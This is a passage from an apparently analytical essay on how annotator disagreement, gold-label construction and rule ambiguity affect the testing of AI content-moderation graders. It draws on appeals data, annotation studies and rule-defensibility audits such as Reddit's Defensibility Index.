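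Out-of-court bodies offer something closer to a second expert opinion. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes in which its staff decided whether platforms had followed their own policies. The staff disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases where they could review the content. In another 7,378 cases the platform did not supply the content, and the centre found for the user by default. Counting these defaults as disagreements would raise the figure to 88%. Maynard finds that platforms lost 85.5% of out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, while the European Commission gives 52% for the first half. Default decisions may be one reason for that difference too.

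The 59% depends heavily on who files the disputes. Three campaign groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, accounted for more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, all about content that platforms had left up. The centre sided with them 68% of the time, and with the Slovak group 84% of the time. Across all cases where a platform had left up content that a user or group reported, the centre overturned 63% of decisions. When people who had reported a post complained to Facebook itself, Facebook removed the post about 10% of the time. The gap could mean that Facebook is too reluctant to reverse its decisions, that the campaign groups choose stronger cases, or that the centre has a lower threshold for finding a violation.

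The centre's decisions are not binding. The centre knows of only a handful of cases from the three groups in which the platform complied. The platforms rejected the other decisions or did not respond.

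## Annotation reports: how expert disagreement becomes one gold label

Appeals and moderation logs mostly cover decisions that somebody revisited. Researchers who build data sets choose the cases before anyone labels them and often give each one to two or more people, so their reports show more clearly how often labellers differ. The reports also describe how the researchers handled the differences, usually by settling on a single label per case.

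Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, reviewed how legal data sets used in machine learning turn expert disagreement into one gold label. All of the data sets removed every trace of disagreement. The publications that introduced them often gave so little detail about how the first labels became the gold standard that readers could hardly judge its reliability. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* gives figures from the review, which covered 29 publications. Average agreement was 0.76 for Cohen's kappa, 0.675 for Fleiss' kappa (a related measure for more than two labellers) and 0.677 for Krippendorff's alpha, and no alpha was above 0.78. Many publications either didn't explain the labelling or mentioned only that a legal expert had done it.

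An average alpha of 0.677 is barely high enough for tentative conclusions by the content analysts' convention. Typical agreement may be lower, because the averages leave out teams that never measured it or chose not to report it.

Some researchers now preserve the disagreement between annotators. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) classifies the arguments in court decisions. When the annotators' labels differed, an arbiter with a legal background chose between them. The researchers published every annotator's labels alongside the arbiter's choices, so a tester can check whether a grader's errors occur where the annotators disagreed.

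### Why published agreement can look too high

One reason is that agreement can be measured before or after annotators revise their labels. In the study of EU legislation, the law students' alpha for exceptions was 0.61 before revision and 0.79 after. The 0.61 estimates how well people working separately apply the guidelines. A reader who sees only the 0.79 could easily take it for the same estimate, although it describes the corrected labels.

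*A large language model-enhanced knowledge graph framework for text-implied public health policy* avoids this confusion. Its three annotators practised on 180 policy clauses, which the researchers left out of the evaluation, and agreement was calculated before any differences were settled. The alphas for judgements about whole clauses, such as whether a policy could be carried out, ranged from 0.69 to 0.78.

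Even agreement measured before any discussion is usually between people who trained together. Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues (2023), in *Annotators-in-the-loop*, cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which pairs of annotators wrote their guidelines together. Agreement improved within each pair but was far worse between annotators from different pairs. A forum that measures agreement between the two moderators who wrote its guidelines may therefore learn little about how a third would apply them.

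Pooling easy and hard cases can also raise the agreement figure. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports a single kappa of 0.813 for its benchmark, ModerationBench, which consists of four sets of 1,000 Bluesky posts. One set is a random sample, and another contains posts that Bluesky's service had moderated. The "near-moderated" set contains similar posts that the service did not moderate. The "safe" set contains posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities.

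| Set of 1,000 posts | Labellers disagreed | Final label "unsafe" | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.1% | 2.7% | 0.62 |
| Near-moderated | 12.0% | 34.6% | 0.75 |
| Moderated | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.57 |
| Safe | 0% | 0% | undefined |

The last column is calculated from the published counts, assuming that posts kept their label when the two labellers agreed. In every set where kappa can be calculated, it must be lower than the pooled 0.813. Pooling raises kappa because the sets differ so much in how many unsafe posts they contain. The pooled figure credits the labellers for agreeing that posts from universities are mostly safe and that posts Bluesky has moderated are mostly unsafe, which is weak evidence of how well they agree on posts of the same kind.

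The 3.1% disagreement on random posts represents 31 disputed posts, in a set with only 27 unsafe ones. The two labellers can have agreed on at most 27 unsafe posts, so they disagreed about more than half of the posts that either of them flagged. They settled 21 of the 31 by discussion, and a third researcher decided the other 10. These decisions could greatly affect a grader's score. The best model in the study found about 18 of the 27 unsafe posts, and each post changes that share by almost four percentage points.

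The labellers refined their guidelines after discussing the random posts, but they disagreed more often on the near-moderated and moderated posts. Most disagreements were about rude, intolerant or threatening content, which Bluesky leaves to human moderators. The labellers were researchers rather than professional moderators and saw each post without its thread, so a platform's own staff might agree more or less often.

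### Marking cases as undecidable, or rewriting the rule

A gold set can include labels other than yes and no. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,166 image-text pairs, with rules drawn from the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. Lu and colleagues labelled 1,248 of the pairs "underdetermined", meaning that the verdict depends on an audience or purpose that the post doesn't reveal. For example, a graphic image may break a rule if someone posts it to shock people, but not if it is part of a medical explanation. The share is high because Lu and colleagues sought out such cases. Experts then decided what the verdict would be for particular audiences and purposes.

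This label would suit the marathon reply if moderators couldn't tell whether the two runners were friends, but not if they disagreed about whether a single message can count as harassment. Lu and colleagues removed a case when a rule had several incompatible readings and the experts couldn't justify choosing one. They removed 86 cases for this and other reasons, such as an image that didn't match its text.

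RuleSafe-VL therefore tests whether a grader notices missing facts, but largely avoids unclear wording. Two experts averaged a macro-F1 of 88.9% at telling underdetermined cases from decidable ones, and the best model reached 64.5%. The experts would probably have scored lower if the ambiguous cases had stayed in. Lu and colleagues also report kappas of 0.75 and 0.76 between experts, but these measure agreement on how to break the policies into parts, not agreement on verdicts.

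In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) dealt with unclear wording by rewriting the rules. They wanted to train a small model to follow any content policy it receives, which required policies under which each text has one correct label. They drafted a policy and had a language model reword it. An AI labelling tool then applied both versions to the same texts. People reviewed only the texts whose labels differed, and used what they learned to revise the draft.

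The team repeated this cycle until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. If each set flags 50 of 1,000 posts, more than 45 of the flagged posts must be the same. The team also wrote stricter and more lenient versions of each policy, so that the same text could be a violation under one and acceptable under another. A model can't label such texts correctly using only a general sense of what is offensive, because the right label depends on the policy.

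The method finds phrases that the labelling tool reads inconsistently, but it doesn't show that people would agree. If the tool misreads both versions in the same way, the labels match and the text never reaches a reviewer. Requiring consistency also limits which rules the method can cover. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out criteria that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, and they concede that the method may not suit highly subjective categories. Harassment was their model's weakest category, with an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.91 on their own hate speech test. They don't know whether inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject caused the lower score.

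The forum could similarly replace "Do not harass other members" with "Do not tell another member to stop posting". Its moderators would probably agree more often, and most would remove the marathon reply. But the new rule would also allow hostile replies that the old one might have prohibited. The forum would have settled the dispute by changing what it prohibits, so a high score under the new rule wouldn't show that a grader can apply the old one.

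### Five moderators, three votes to two

Suppose five of the forum's moderators judge the marathon reply separately. Three would remove it and two would leave it up. The table shows the score a grader would get on this post under five ways of handling the votes.

| Method | Gold label | Score for "remove" | Score for "leave up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Remove | 1 | 0 |
| Senior moderator decides | The senior moderator's verdict | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
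| Moderators discuss it | The verdict they settle on | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Drop the post | None | Not counted | Not counted |
| Keep all five votes | 3 remove, 2 leave up | 0.6 | 0.4 |

**Majority vote.** The post gets the same label as one that all five moderators would remove. *Disambiguating sentiment annotation* criticises this loss of information in data sets on the emotional tone of texts. The label also depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of all the forum's moderators would remove the post, a new panel of five would vote to remove it only 68% of the time. A grader that always gives the verdict most of the forum's moderators favour would therefore lose the point on nearly a third of such posts.

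Majority labels also affect what a grader learns, because many models are trained to estimate how likely each label is. On posts that 60% of moderators would remove, a model that perfectly fits the majority labels of five-person panels will estimate a 68% chance of a "remove" label. On posts that 90% would remove, it will estimate 99%. If the forum wants automatic removal only when at least two thirds of its moderators would agree, this grader will wrongly remove the 60% posts. The distortion does no harm if the forum needs only a yes or a no, because 60% and 68% are both more than half. Majority labels then help by filtering out many slips.

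Zanoli and colleagues describe **senior adjudication** as a widely accepted method for legal data. It is the right choice if the senior person has authority over what the rule means, but the gold set then reflects that person's threshold on every disputed case.

A French data set shows how strong the effect can be. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, asked whether passages from court decisions applied particular articles of the Civil Code without citing them. Two legally trained annotators agreed on 66.6% of 1,015 pairs of passage and article, with a kappa of 0.33. A third, also legally trained, decided the other 339 and sided with the first annotator 73.5% of the time. That might suggest that the third generally trusted the first annotator's judgement, but the published totals imply a different pattern:

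| First two verdicts | Disputed pairs | Third annotator said yes |
|---|---|---|
| First yes, second no | 83 | 9 |
| First no, second yes | 256 | 16 |

The third annotator said no to 93% of the disputed pairs, almost regardless of which annotator had said yes. The third agreed with the first so often mainly because the first had usually said no in these pairs. The gold set has 450 yes labels, close to the 425 it would have if a yes label had required both of the first two annotators to say yes.

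The third annotator may well have been right. In 43% of the disputes, the third judged that the passage only described facts or a party's claims. In one of the harder disputes, a court called a copy of a loan agreement a "beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from the Civil Code. The second annotator thought the court was applying the Code. The first thought the separate consumer credit rules governed the case, and the third agreed.

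Whether or not these verdicts were right, scoring against them favors graders that also tend to mark pairs "no". A grader that marked every disputed pair "no" would match the gold labels for 93% of those pairs. A grader trained on these labels would learn to mark borderline passages "no".

**Discussion.** If one of the two dissenting moderators shows the others that they misread the post, discussion corrects the mistake. But people can also reach agreement because one of them gives in, as one of Webber's two students may have done. In *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*, experts checked greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. They could mark an entry as unresolvable after an in-person discussion, but never did. That is plausible for emissions data, because a report usually contains a figure to find. It would be more suspicious if a forum's moderators never used such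 an option for harassment.

Discussion is more useful when it also settles later cases. In the study by Zanoli and colleagues, the nine lawyers dividing Italian judgments into sections met three times to negotiate their guidelines. Judges often announce a decision in the middle of their reasoning, so the lawyers agreed that a passage of reasoning could contain a decision, and they all had the same answer for every such passage. A grader trained on the labels can learn a convention like this, but it can't learn much from how an argument over a single post was settled if a similar post may be decided the other way.

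If the forum keeps all the votes, the tester can score the grader against each moderator in turn and average the results, as Resnick and colleagues recommend. An answer of "remove" then earns 0.6. A grader trained on the individual votes learns that about 60% of moderators would remove such posts. The forum can also calculate a majority label later, but it would lose the individual votes if it stored only that label.

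The drawback is that mistakes count as votes. If one of five moderators misreads a plain violation, the 4–1 record makes a clear case look doubtful. The forum can reduce this by asking moderators to recheck a sample of their verdicts before it stores them. It should also keep the moderators' reasons, since the votes alone don't explain a 3–2 split.

### What happens when disputed cases are dropped

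Researchers may drop disputed cases from a data set because they don't trust the labels, or to get better results. Two annotators labelled YouTube comments on two topics for *Identifying Political Sentiments on YouTube*, and agreed on 86.6% of the comments on one topic and 82.5% on the other. The researchers kept only the comments the annotators agreed on, and said they did so to get better results from their models.

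Dropping disputed cases can hide the difference between a good grader and a mediocre one. Suppose 800 of a forum's 1,000 test posts are clear and the other 200 are disputed. Two graders are each right on 95% of the clear posts, but on the disputed posts one matches the majority label 60% of the time and the other 80%. They score 88% and 92% on all 1,000 posts, but both score 95% if the forum drops the disputed ones.

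Keeping only the posts that two moderators agree on also doesn't reliably remove the arguable cases. If 60% of moderators would remove a post, two chosen at random will agree about it 52% of the time, so about half of such posts would stay in the forum's gold set. Of those, 31% would carry a label that most moderators would reject, even though the set would appear free of disagreement.

In the French data, dropping disputed pairs can affect different scores differently. The best classifier, a combination of four models, gave a wrong "yes" label to 8.4% of the "no" pairs on which the first two annotators agreed and 14.3% of those on which they disagreed. Disputed pairs accounted for 45 of its 66 false positives. If Floro and colleagues had dropped these pairs, the share of its "yes" labels that were correct would have risen from about 81% to about 92%.

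Most of that rise would have come from a change in the mix of cases. About 63% of the agreed pairs have a yes label, compared with 44% of the whole set, so a yes verdict is more likely to be right on the agreed pairs even if the classifier is no better at judging them. Its overall accuracy would have fallen slightly, from 77% to between 72% and 75%, because it missed many true yes cases and nearly all of the disputed pairs ended up with a no label. A tester who drops disputed cases should therefore report how many were removed and the balance of yes and no labels before and after.

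The missing cases are the ones that would help a grader in training learn where the threshold for harassment lies. Obvious insults and friendly congratulations fit many possible thresholds. A grader trained only on such posts must still judge the marathon reply, and its verdict may depend on accidents of its training. Dropping a post that nobody can label correctly without the rest of the thread does less harm, as long as the grader will see the thread when it is used.

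### Where to spend extra expert labels

A forum can get a majority of three by asking a third moderator only when the first two disagree, because a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. The French team needed 2.33 labels per pair this way instead of three. The shortcut gives the same labels only if the third moderator judges each post as they would have without knowing about the disagreement. If they treat the disagreement as a reason to leave a post up, the gold set will be more lenient.

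Once a forum has some labels for each post, it has to decide which posts should get more. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) argues that choosing the posts on which an AI grader is least certain wastes expert time. A grader can be uncertain because it can't predict what the experts think, which more labels can fix, or because it predicts that the experts are split, in which case more labels will only confirm the split.

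Lail's method asks the grader to predict how the experts would divide, and counts the prediction as a certain number of real votes. Suppose the grader predicts an even split on two posts, and each prediction counts as five votes. Nobody has labelled the first post, while ten moderators have split five to five on the second. The estimated share of experts who would vote to remove is 50% for both posts, so a ranking by total uncertainty would treat them alike. But one more vote to remove would raise the estimate to 58% for the first post and only 53% for the second, so the next label should go to the first.

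Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 labels from annotators who had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. The method started with at most ten labels per pair and chose a tenth of the pairs for further labelling. This removed 83% more error from the estimated splits than choosing the pairs with the highest total uncertainty. However, choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well, because the grader's predictions were about equally trustworthy on every pair and only the number of existing labels mattered much.

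A forum can therefore start with the simple method. But the evidence comes from crowd workers comparing sentences, and Lail's method might do better where a grader knows some kinds of case much better than others. The grader's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. In a separate test, it predicted the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions, and its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no useful information and 15 when its predictions were almost exactly right.

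Lail aims to estimate how experts divide. If the forum instead wants to correct slips, it can start with disputed posts, since one of two conflicting verdicts may be a mistake. To find slips, Lu and colleagues queried two AI models twice about each case and sent every case with a split result to experts. The experts revised or resolved 440 of the 1,161 cases they reviewed, which suggests that the splits often pointed to real problems.

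Posts that divide AI models may also divide people, though. For ModerationBench, two researchers judged which of two models had made the better decision on posts the models had labelled differently, and the researchers agreed with a kappa of only 0.27. A single extra opinion on such a post adds little more than a vote. The forum would learn more by collecting several opinions, or by asking whether the rule needs another sentence.

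Some of the budget should also go to cases on which everyone agrees, because a shared mistake produces no dispute. Lu and colleagues had experts audit 300 randomly chosen cases on which all four AI judgements matched. Floro and colleagues, who had used an AI model to select likely yes cases, made a similar check by having annotators label 100 of the pairs the model had rejected. The annotators disagreed on only two and in the end found no yes cases. Finding none in 100 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and finding none in 300 would be consistent with a rate of up to about 1%. If 3% of a forum's posts break the harassment rule, an audit of 100 unflagged posts could find no violations even if the moderators were missing half of them.

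## Audits against the rule text: cases where more than one verdict is allowed

A forum's gold set records only what its moderators decided, however carefully the forum combines their votes. A tester can instead check the grader's verdict against the rule itself. Only "remove" passes if the rule plainly prohibits the post, but if the wording leaves the matter open, as in Hart's penumbra, either verdict passes, whichever one the moderators chose.

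O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who both work at Reddit, tried this in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* on more than 193,000 moderation decisions about Reddit content. An AI model made the decisions for research, and Reddit did not enforce any of them. The "agreement trap" is that when the rules permit two verdicts, a score based on human labels counts one of them as an error.

### How the audit works

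A second AI model, the auditor, receives the content, the site-wide and community rules, a collection of the community's past decisions, and the verdict under review. Its task is to decide whether that verdict can be derived from the rules, not to moderate the post afresh. It answers in a fixed order:

1. the reasoning that leads from the rules to the verdict
2. the rule that the reasoning relies on
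3. how much weight precedent carries
4. whether the rules could also support the opposite verdict (the "inverse check")
5. how defensible the verdict is

The auditor has to cite a rule before choosing one of three levels of defensibility, which is meant to tie the level to the text. A verdict is robustly defensible if a rule directly and unambiguously authorises it, and plausibly defensible if the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it. It is indefensible if no rule authorises it, if the content actually complies with the cited rule, or if the reasoning uses ideas that appear nowhere in the rules. Either verdict on the marathon reply would probably be plausibly defensible, although removing it for "spam" would be indefensible.

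The Defensibility Index is the share of verdicts at the first two levels. The Ambiguity Index is the share of verdicts for which the answer to the inverse check is "yes".

| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions audited | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| F1 against human labels | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |

The random sample reflects ordinary traffic in 398 communities, while the balanced sample contains more contested cases. In the balanced sample, the first model disagreed with the human label 6,760 times. The auditor judged the model's verdict defensible in 5,449 of those cases (80.6%) and indefensible in the other 1,311.

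### Defensible verdicts and arguable cases

In the document-review study, Grossman and Cormack called only about 5% of disagreements arguable. The 80.6% figure does not contradict them, because a disagreement counts as "defensible" here whenever the model's verdict passes, even if the moderator's was plainly wrong.

The published figures give a rough estimate of how many of these cases allowed either verdict. An Ambiguity Index of 24.9% means that the inverse check came back "yes" for about 4,950 decisions in the balanced sample, fewer than the 5,449 defensible disagreements. Many of the 4,950 were indefensible verdicts. In repeated audits of the random sample, the check came back "yes" for 86% to 90% of indefensible verdicts. This is expected, because if no rule supports removing a post, the rules usually support leaving it up. If the balanced sample is similar, the auditor thought the opposite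 verdict was also possible for only about 2,700 of its defensible verdicts.

So in at least half of the defensible disagreements, the auditor accepted the model's verdict and found no support in the rules for the moderator's. O'Herlihy and Català describe some disagreements as "implicit norm enforcement", where the moderator applied context or customs that aren't in the written rules. The moderator may also have made a mistake, or the auditor may have missed a rule.

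Because of the same overlap, the Ambiguity Index is too high as a measure of how unclear the rules are. In the random sample, roughly 7 of its 18.3 points probably come from verdicts that the auditor considered wrong.

### Why defensibility is so much higher than F1

The paper's central result is the gap between F1 and the Defensibility Index, which is 46.6 points in the random sample and 33 in the balanced one. Part of the gap is unrelated to ambiguity, because F1 excludes posts that both the grader and the moderator left up, while the Defensibility Index counts them in the grader's favor. Suppose moderators remove 100 of 1,000 posts and a grader also removes 100, including 46 of the same posts. Its F1 is 46%, but it agrees with the moderators on 89% of posts. A defensibility rate of 92% would then be only three points above raw agreement.

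In the balanced sample, 6,760 of the 19,899 decisions were disagreements, so raw agreement was 66%. This means about 12 of the 33 points come from using F1 instead of raw agreement. The remaining 21 points are a better estimate of how much the change of standard matters.

Approvals are also easier to defend than removals, because a removal needs a rule that authorises it, while an approval needs only the absence of a violation. If 5% of posts plainly broke a rule, a grader that left up every post would have an F1 of zero on removals, but 95% of its verdicts would be defensible. A defensibility rate is a poor measure of whether a grader catches violations unless the tester reports it separately for posts that clearly contain one.

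### Checking the auditor

All of these figures depend on an AI auditor's judgement of what the rules allow, and a lenient auditor would pass most verdicts. In the balanced sample, it passed about 91% of the verdicts that matched the human label and 81% of those that contradicted it. The small difference could mean that the model being audited usually had good reasons when it disagreed with moderators, or that the auditor accepts almost any reasonable-sounding argument.

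A different auditor might also give different answers. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI models judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. Their agreement was only 0.42 (Fleiss' kappa). One dispute concerned a detailed science curriculum for home schooling that left out evolution and climate change. One judge found no falsehood in it, but the specification doesn't settle whether a deliberate omission can violate a duty to be factual.

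In at least one analysis of the balanced sample, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both made the decisions and audited them. O'Herlihy and Català acknowledge that using one model for both tasks can inflate the auditor's confidence, and they offer four replies to the objection that the indices only reflect the auditor's preferences.

The first claim is that an auditor biased towards the first model would have produced a low defensibility rate. This seems backwards, since such a bias would produce a high rate, and the reported rate was high.

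The second is a survey in which 121 people rated the defensibility of 30 decisions. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's levels, which is evidence that people and the auditor order cases similarly. But the correlation would be just as high if the auditor passed many verdicts that the respondents would have rejected, so it doesn't show whether the auditor is too lenient. The paper does not say that the respondents were moderators.

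The third reply is that the Ambiguity Index changed when the auditor received more detailed versions of the same rules, which shows that the index responds to the text. The fourth is that the auditor's answers varied more across repeated runs on cases it had labeled ambiguous. This shows that two measurements of the same model agree, but not that either is right.

The repeated runs also show that a single audit may not settle whether a verdict is defensible. The auditor judged 100 cases, chosen to include many unstable ones, 1,000 times each. For 44 of the cases, it called the verdict indefensible in between 10% and 90% of runs, even though the randomness of its output was set low.

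The best evidence against leniency comes from an adversarial test. O'Herlihy and Català mixed 800 ordinary cases with 123 in which the verdict had been switched and 77 with an invented justification. They combined a score based on the auditor's confidence with a program that checks whether the cited rule resembles the real text. Together these caught 115 of the 123 switched verdicts, so the method does not simply pass whatever it receives. (How clear those cases were matters a great deal, because switching the verdict on an open case should not make it indefensible.)

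The method caught only 54 of the 77 invented justifications. The 23 it missed were for approving posts that should have been removed according to the human labels. They cited real rules but stretched them, mostly rules about subjective matters. Neither check could distinguish these approvals from verdicts that an open rule permits. O'Herlihy and Català note that the Ambiguity Index flags the same kinds of rules, and take this as confirmation that it finds unclear ones. But the overlap also suggests that, under a forum rule like "Do not harass other members", the auditor may describe a plain mistake as a reasonable difference of opinion.

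### Scoring with sets of acceptable verdicts

A forum can use the same idea without an AI auditor. Before testing a grader, people who know the rule list the acceptable verdicts for each post, and the grader gets a point for any verdict on the list. Here are two graders on five posts:

| Post | Acceptable verdicts | Moderator's label | Grader X | Grader Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to come to a member's home | Remove | Remove | Remove | Remove |
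| The same insult under ten of a member's posts | Remove | Remove | Remove | Leave up |
| Congratulations on a race | Leave up | Leave up | Leave up | Leave up |
| The marathon reply | Either | Remove | Leave up | Remove |
| Sarcastic remark about a member's pace | Either | Leave up | Remove | Leave up |
| **Score against the moderator** | | | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Score against the sets** | | | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

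Grader Y scores higher against the moderator's labels because its verdicts on the two open posts happen to match the moderator's, although it misses a plain case of harassment. Scoring against the sets of allowed verdicts puts Grader X ahead.

Set scoring also makes the test easier. A grader that flips a coin would average 50% against the moderator's verdicts but 70% against the sets, because either verdict counts as correct on the open posts. A tester should therefore also report the score on the three clear posts alone, where X scores 3, Y scores 2 and the coin flipper averages 1.5. The result also depends on who writes the sets. If the writer decides that leaving up the repeated insults is defensible too, both graders score 5 of 5.

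Another weakness is that X gets full marks for "leave up" on the marathon reply even if it can't tell that the post is open. The forum could let graders answer "either" and give credit only when the answer matches the full set of allowed verdicts. A grader that always answered "either" would then fail on the clear posts.

Ordinary votes can't supply these sets. Suppose six of ten moderators vote to remove the marathon reply and four vote to leave it up. Each may find only one verdict acceptable, or all ten may find both acceptable and six happened to choose removal. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call such votes "forced choice" and a rater's list of acceptable answers a "response set". They prove that you can't work out from the votes alone how common each response set is, unless raters are told what to answer when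 more than one verdict is reasonable.

They then tested whether this affects the choice of grader, using nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. The grader chosen by its agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, the best grader for toxicity ranked second to last when graders were compared using forced-choice labels.

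Guerdan and colleagues had response sets from the models in these experiments, but only forced choices from people. They therefore assumed a probability that someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, and varied it over the range they had measured in the models. On a task about the fluency of summaries, that probability ran from 0.10 to 0.53 depending on the model. The experiments show how badly forced choice can mislead if people accept a second answer at these rates, but we still need to ask people for their response sets to learn whether they do.

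Guerdan and colleagues' simplest recommendation is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. If a forum already has forced-choice labels, it can ask raters for both a forced choice and a response set (every answer they consider reasonable) on a small subset, then use these pairs to estimate the response sets for the rest. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings were enough to choose graders almost as well as with complete response sets.

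Open cases also affect a forum that only wants to count violations. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, propose reporting a range whose low end counts every ambiguous text as a "no" and whose high end counts every one as a "yes". If 30 of 1,000 posts clearly break the harassment rule and another 20 are open, the violation rate is between 3% and 5%. They advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever a defensible alternative can't be ruled out, since missing an ambiguous text can make the range too narrow.

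### Adding detail to the rules

If open wording causes disagreement, a forum may be able to reduce it by writing more detailed rules. O'Herlihy and Català tested this with r/AskReddit, whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade and publish them at three levels of detail. The auditor judged the same 37,286 decisions three times, and only the rule text changed.

| Rule text | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index |
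|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 97.4% | 18.2% |
| Titles with short descriptions and examples | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| Full text with exceptions and worked examples | 98.1% | 7.4% |

Measured ambiguity fell by 10.8 points, and the short descriptions accounted for 9.4 of them. Most of the change was in removals, where the Ambiguity Index fell from 32.0% to 10.2% and the robustly defensible share rose from 48.5% to 74.6%. Few verdicts moved into or out of the indefensible level, so the extra text mainly turned plausible verdicts into robust ones.

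The experiment measured an AI model's reading of the rules, not disagreement between moderators. Nobody rewrote the rules. The exceptions and examples already existed, but the titles left them out. If moderators work from a full page of guidance and testers give the grader only "Do not harass other members", some of what looks like ambiguity is missing information. Judging by the figures, a forum that wants to write more could start with a sentence or two of description and a few examples.

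Nakamura and two colleagues, all PhD students, classified 100 texts by whether they concerned an adversary's domestic politics, a task from an earlier political science study. They then wrote clearer definitions, rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases, and classified the same texts again. Their agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement between people and most of the recent AI models also rose, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions. Other human coders might improve less, because these three had written the new instructions and had already seen the texts.

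Some disagreement remains after such revisions. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers refined their guidelines on about 50 pilot samples before five people labelled each item. The paper attributes the remaining disagreements to boundary cases rather than unclear guidelines, because all five labels differed only about 1% of the time. This is weak evidence, since an unclear guideline could easily split five people three to two.

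### Rewriting rules until models agree

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) automated the rewriting of rules, starting with 56 adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for its model Claude. One AI model judged whether conversations complied with each rule, using 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law, such as reading the words narrowly or the purpose broadly. Another model then revised the five rules that caused the most disagreement.

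They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all 12 readings give the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly. One dissenting reading out of 12 gives about 0.41. The table shows three of the rules, in shortened form, with their average entropy on 5,000 conversations that were not used in the rewriting.

| Original rule | Entropy | Revised rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
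| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |

The first revision shows how such a large drop is possible. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a literal reader could say it breaks the original rule, while a reader who looks to the rule's purpose would say the rule is irrelevant. Under the revised rule, both would say the recipe complies. But a reply that describes torture neutrally may break the original rule and comply with the revised one. Seven people checked the revisions for changes of meaning, and most found no substantial shift in the versions chosen. People had no other part in the experiment, so the results don't show that people would agree more often under the new rules.

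He and colleagues also tried keeping the rules unchanged and telling the AI models how to interpret them. Without such guidance, the five models split on more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. On the five most disputed rules, specifying a method of interpretation usually reduced disagreement, although the best method varied by rule. A forum could likewise tell its moderators and its grader whether to follow a rule's wording or its purpose when the two conflict.

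More agreement does not guarantee better verdicts, as Rhodes (2026) found on a different task in *Not Self-Decidable*. Four AI models sorted legal requirements into those that a fixed check can settle, such as a deadline, and those that need judgement. More detailed instructions, with a decision procedure and worked examples, cut the share of requirements the models disagreed on by 31 percentage points for the EU's AI Act and 20 for guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator.

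The extra instructions moved the models from divided to unanimous on 71 requirements, but their new consensus was right only 57.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% where they had agreed without the instructions. The 71 were harder, and the instructions did help, since the models' majority vote on them had previously been right 49.3% of the time. But always answering "a fixed check can settle this" would have been right on 74.6% of them. When Rhodes replaced the worked examples with eight others that were equally correct, the resulting consensus was right 75.9% of the time. These percentages are approximate because an AI model supplied the answers that counted as correct. Still, a forum that adds examples to its harassment rule should check the new verdicts against what it wants to prohibit.

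### The case for leaving some rules open

O'Herlihy and Català don't think platforms should remove all the ambiguity they find. Reddit writes many of its rules as principles so that moderators can deal with new situations without waiting for a rewrite. Very specific rules can also create loopholes, as the forum's rule would if it prohibited only telling another member to stop posting.

An open rule loses its flexibility if a grader always applies one reading of it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes this risk for judges who ask a language model what a disputed word means. A judge would normally compare several definitions and justify choosing one, but the model's answer can look like a fact about the language and lead the judge to overlook the other readings. Similarly, the moderators who disagree about the marathon reply can argue about what harassment is, but they have less reason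 to if a grader silently settles the question for every similar post.

O'Herlihy and Català propose automating decisions only in communities where the rules are clear. A community would qualify if, over at least 25 decisions, its Defensibility Index was at least 90% and its Ambiguity Index at most 15%. People would handle decisions in the other communities. In their data, this would automate 78.6% of decisions, and the auditor judged 2.72% of those indefensible, compared with 5.66% of all decisions. However, because whole communities qualify, a post like the marathon reply would still get an automatic verdict in a community with mostly clear rules.

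## Grader validation studies: comparing an AI grader with experts

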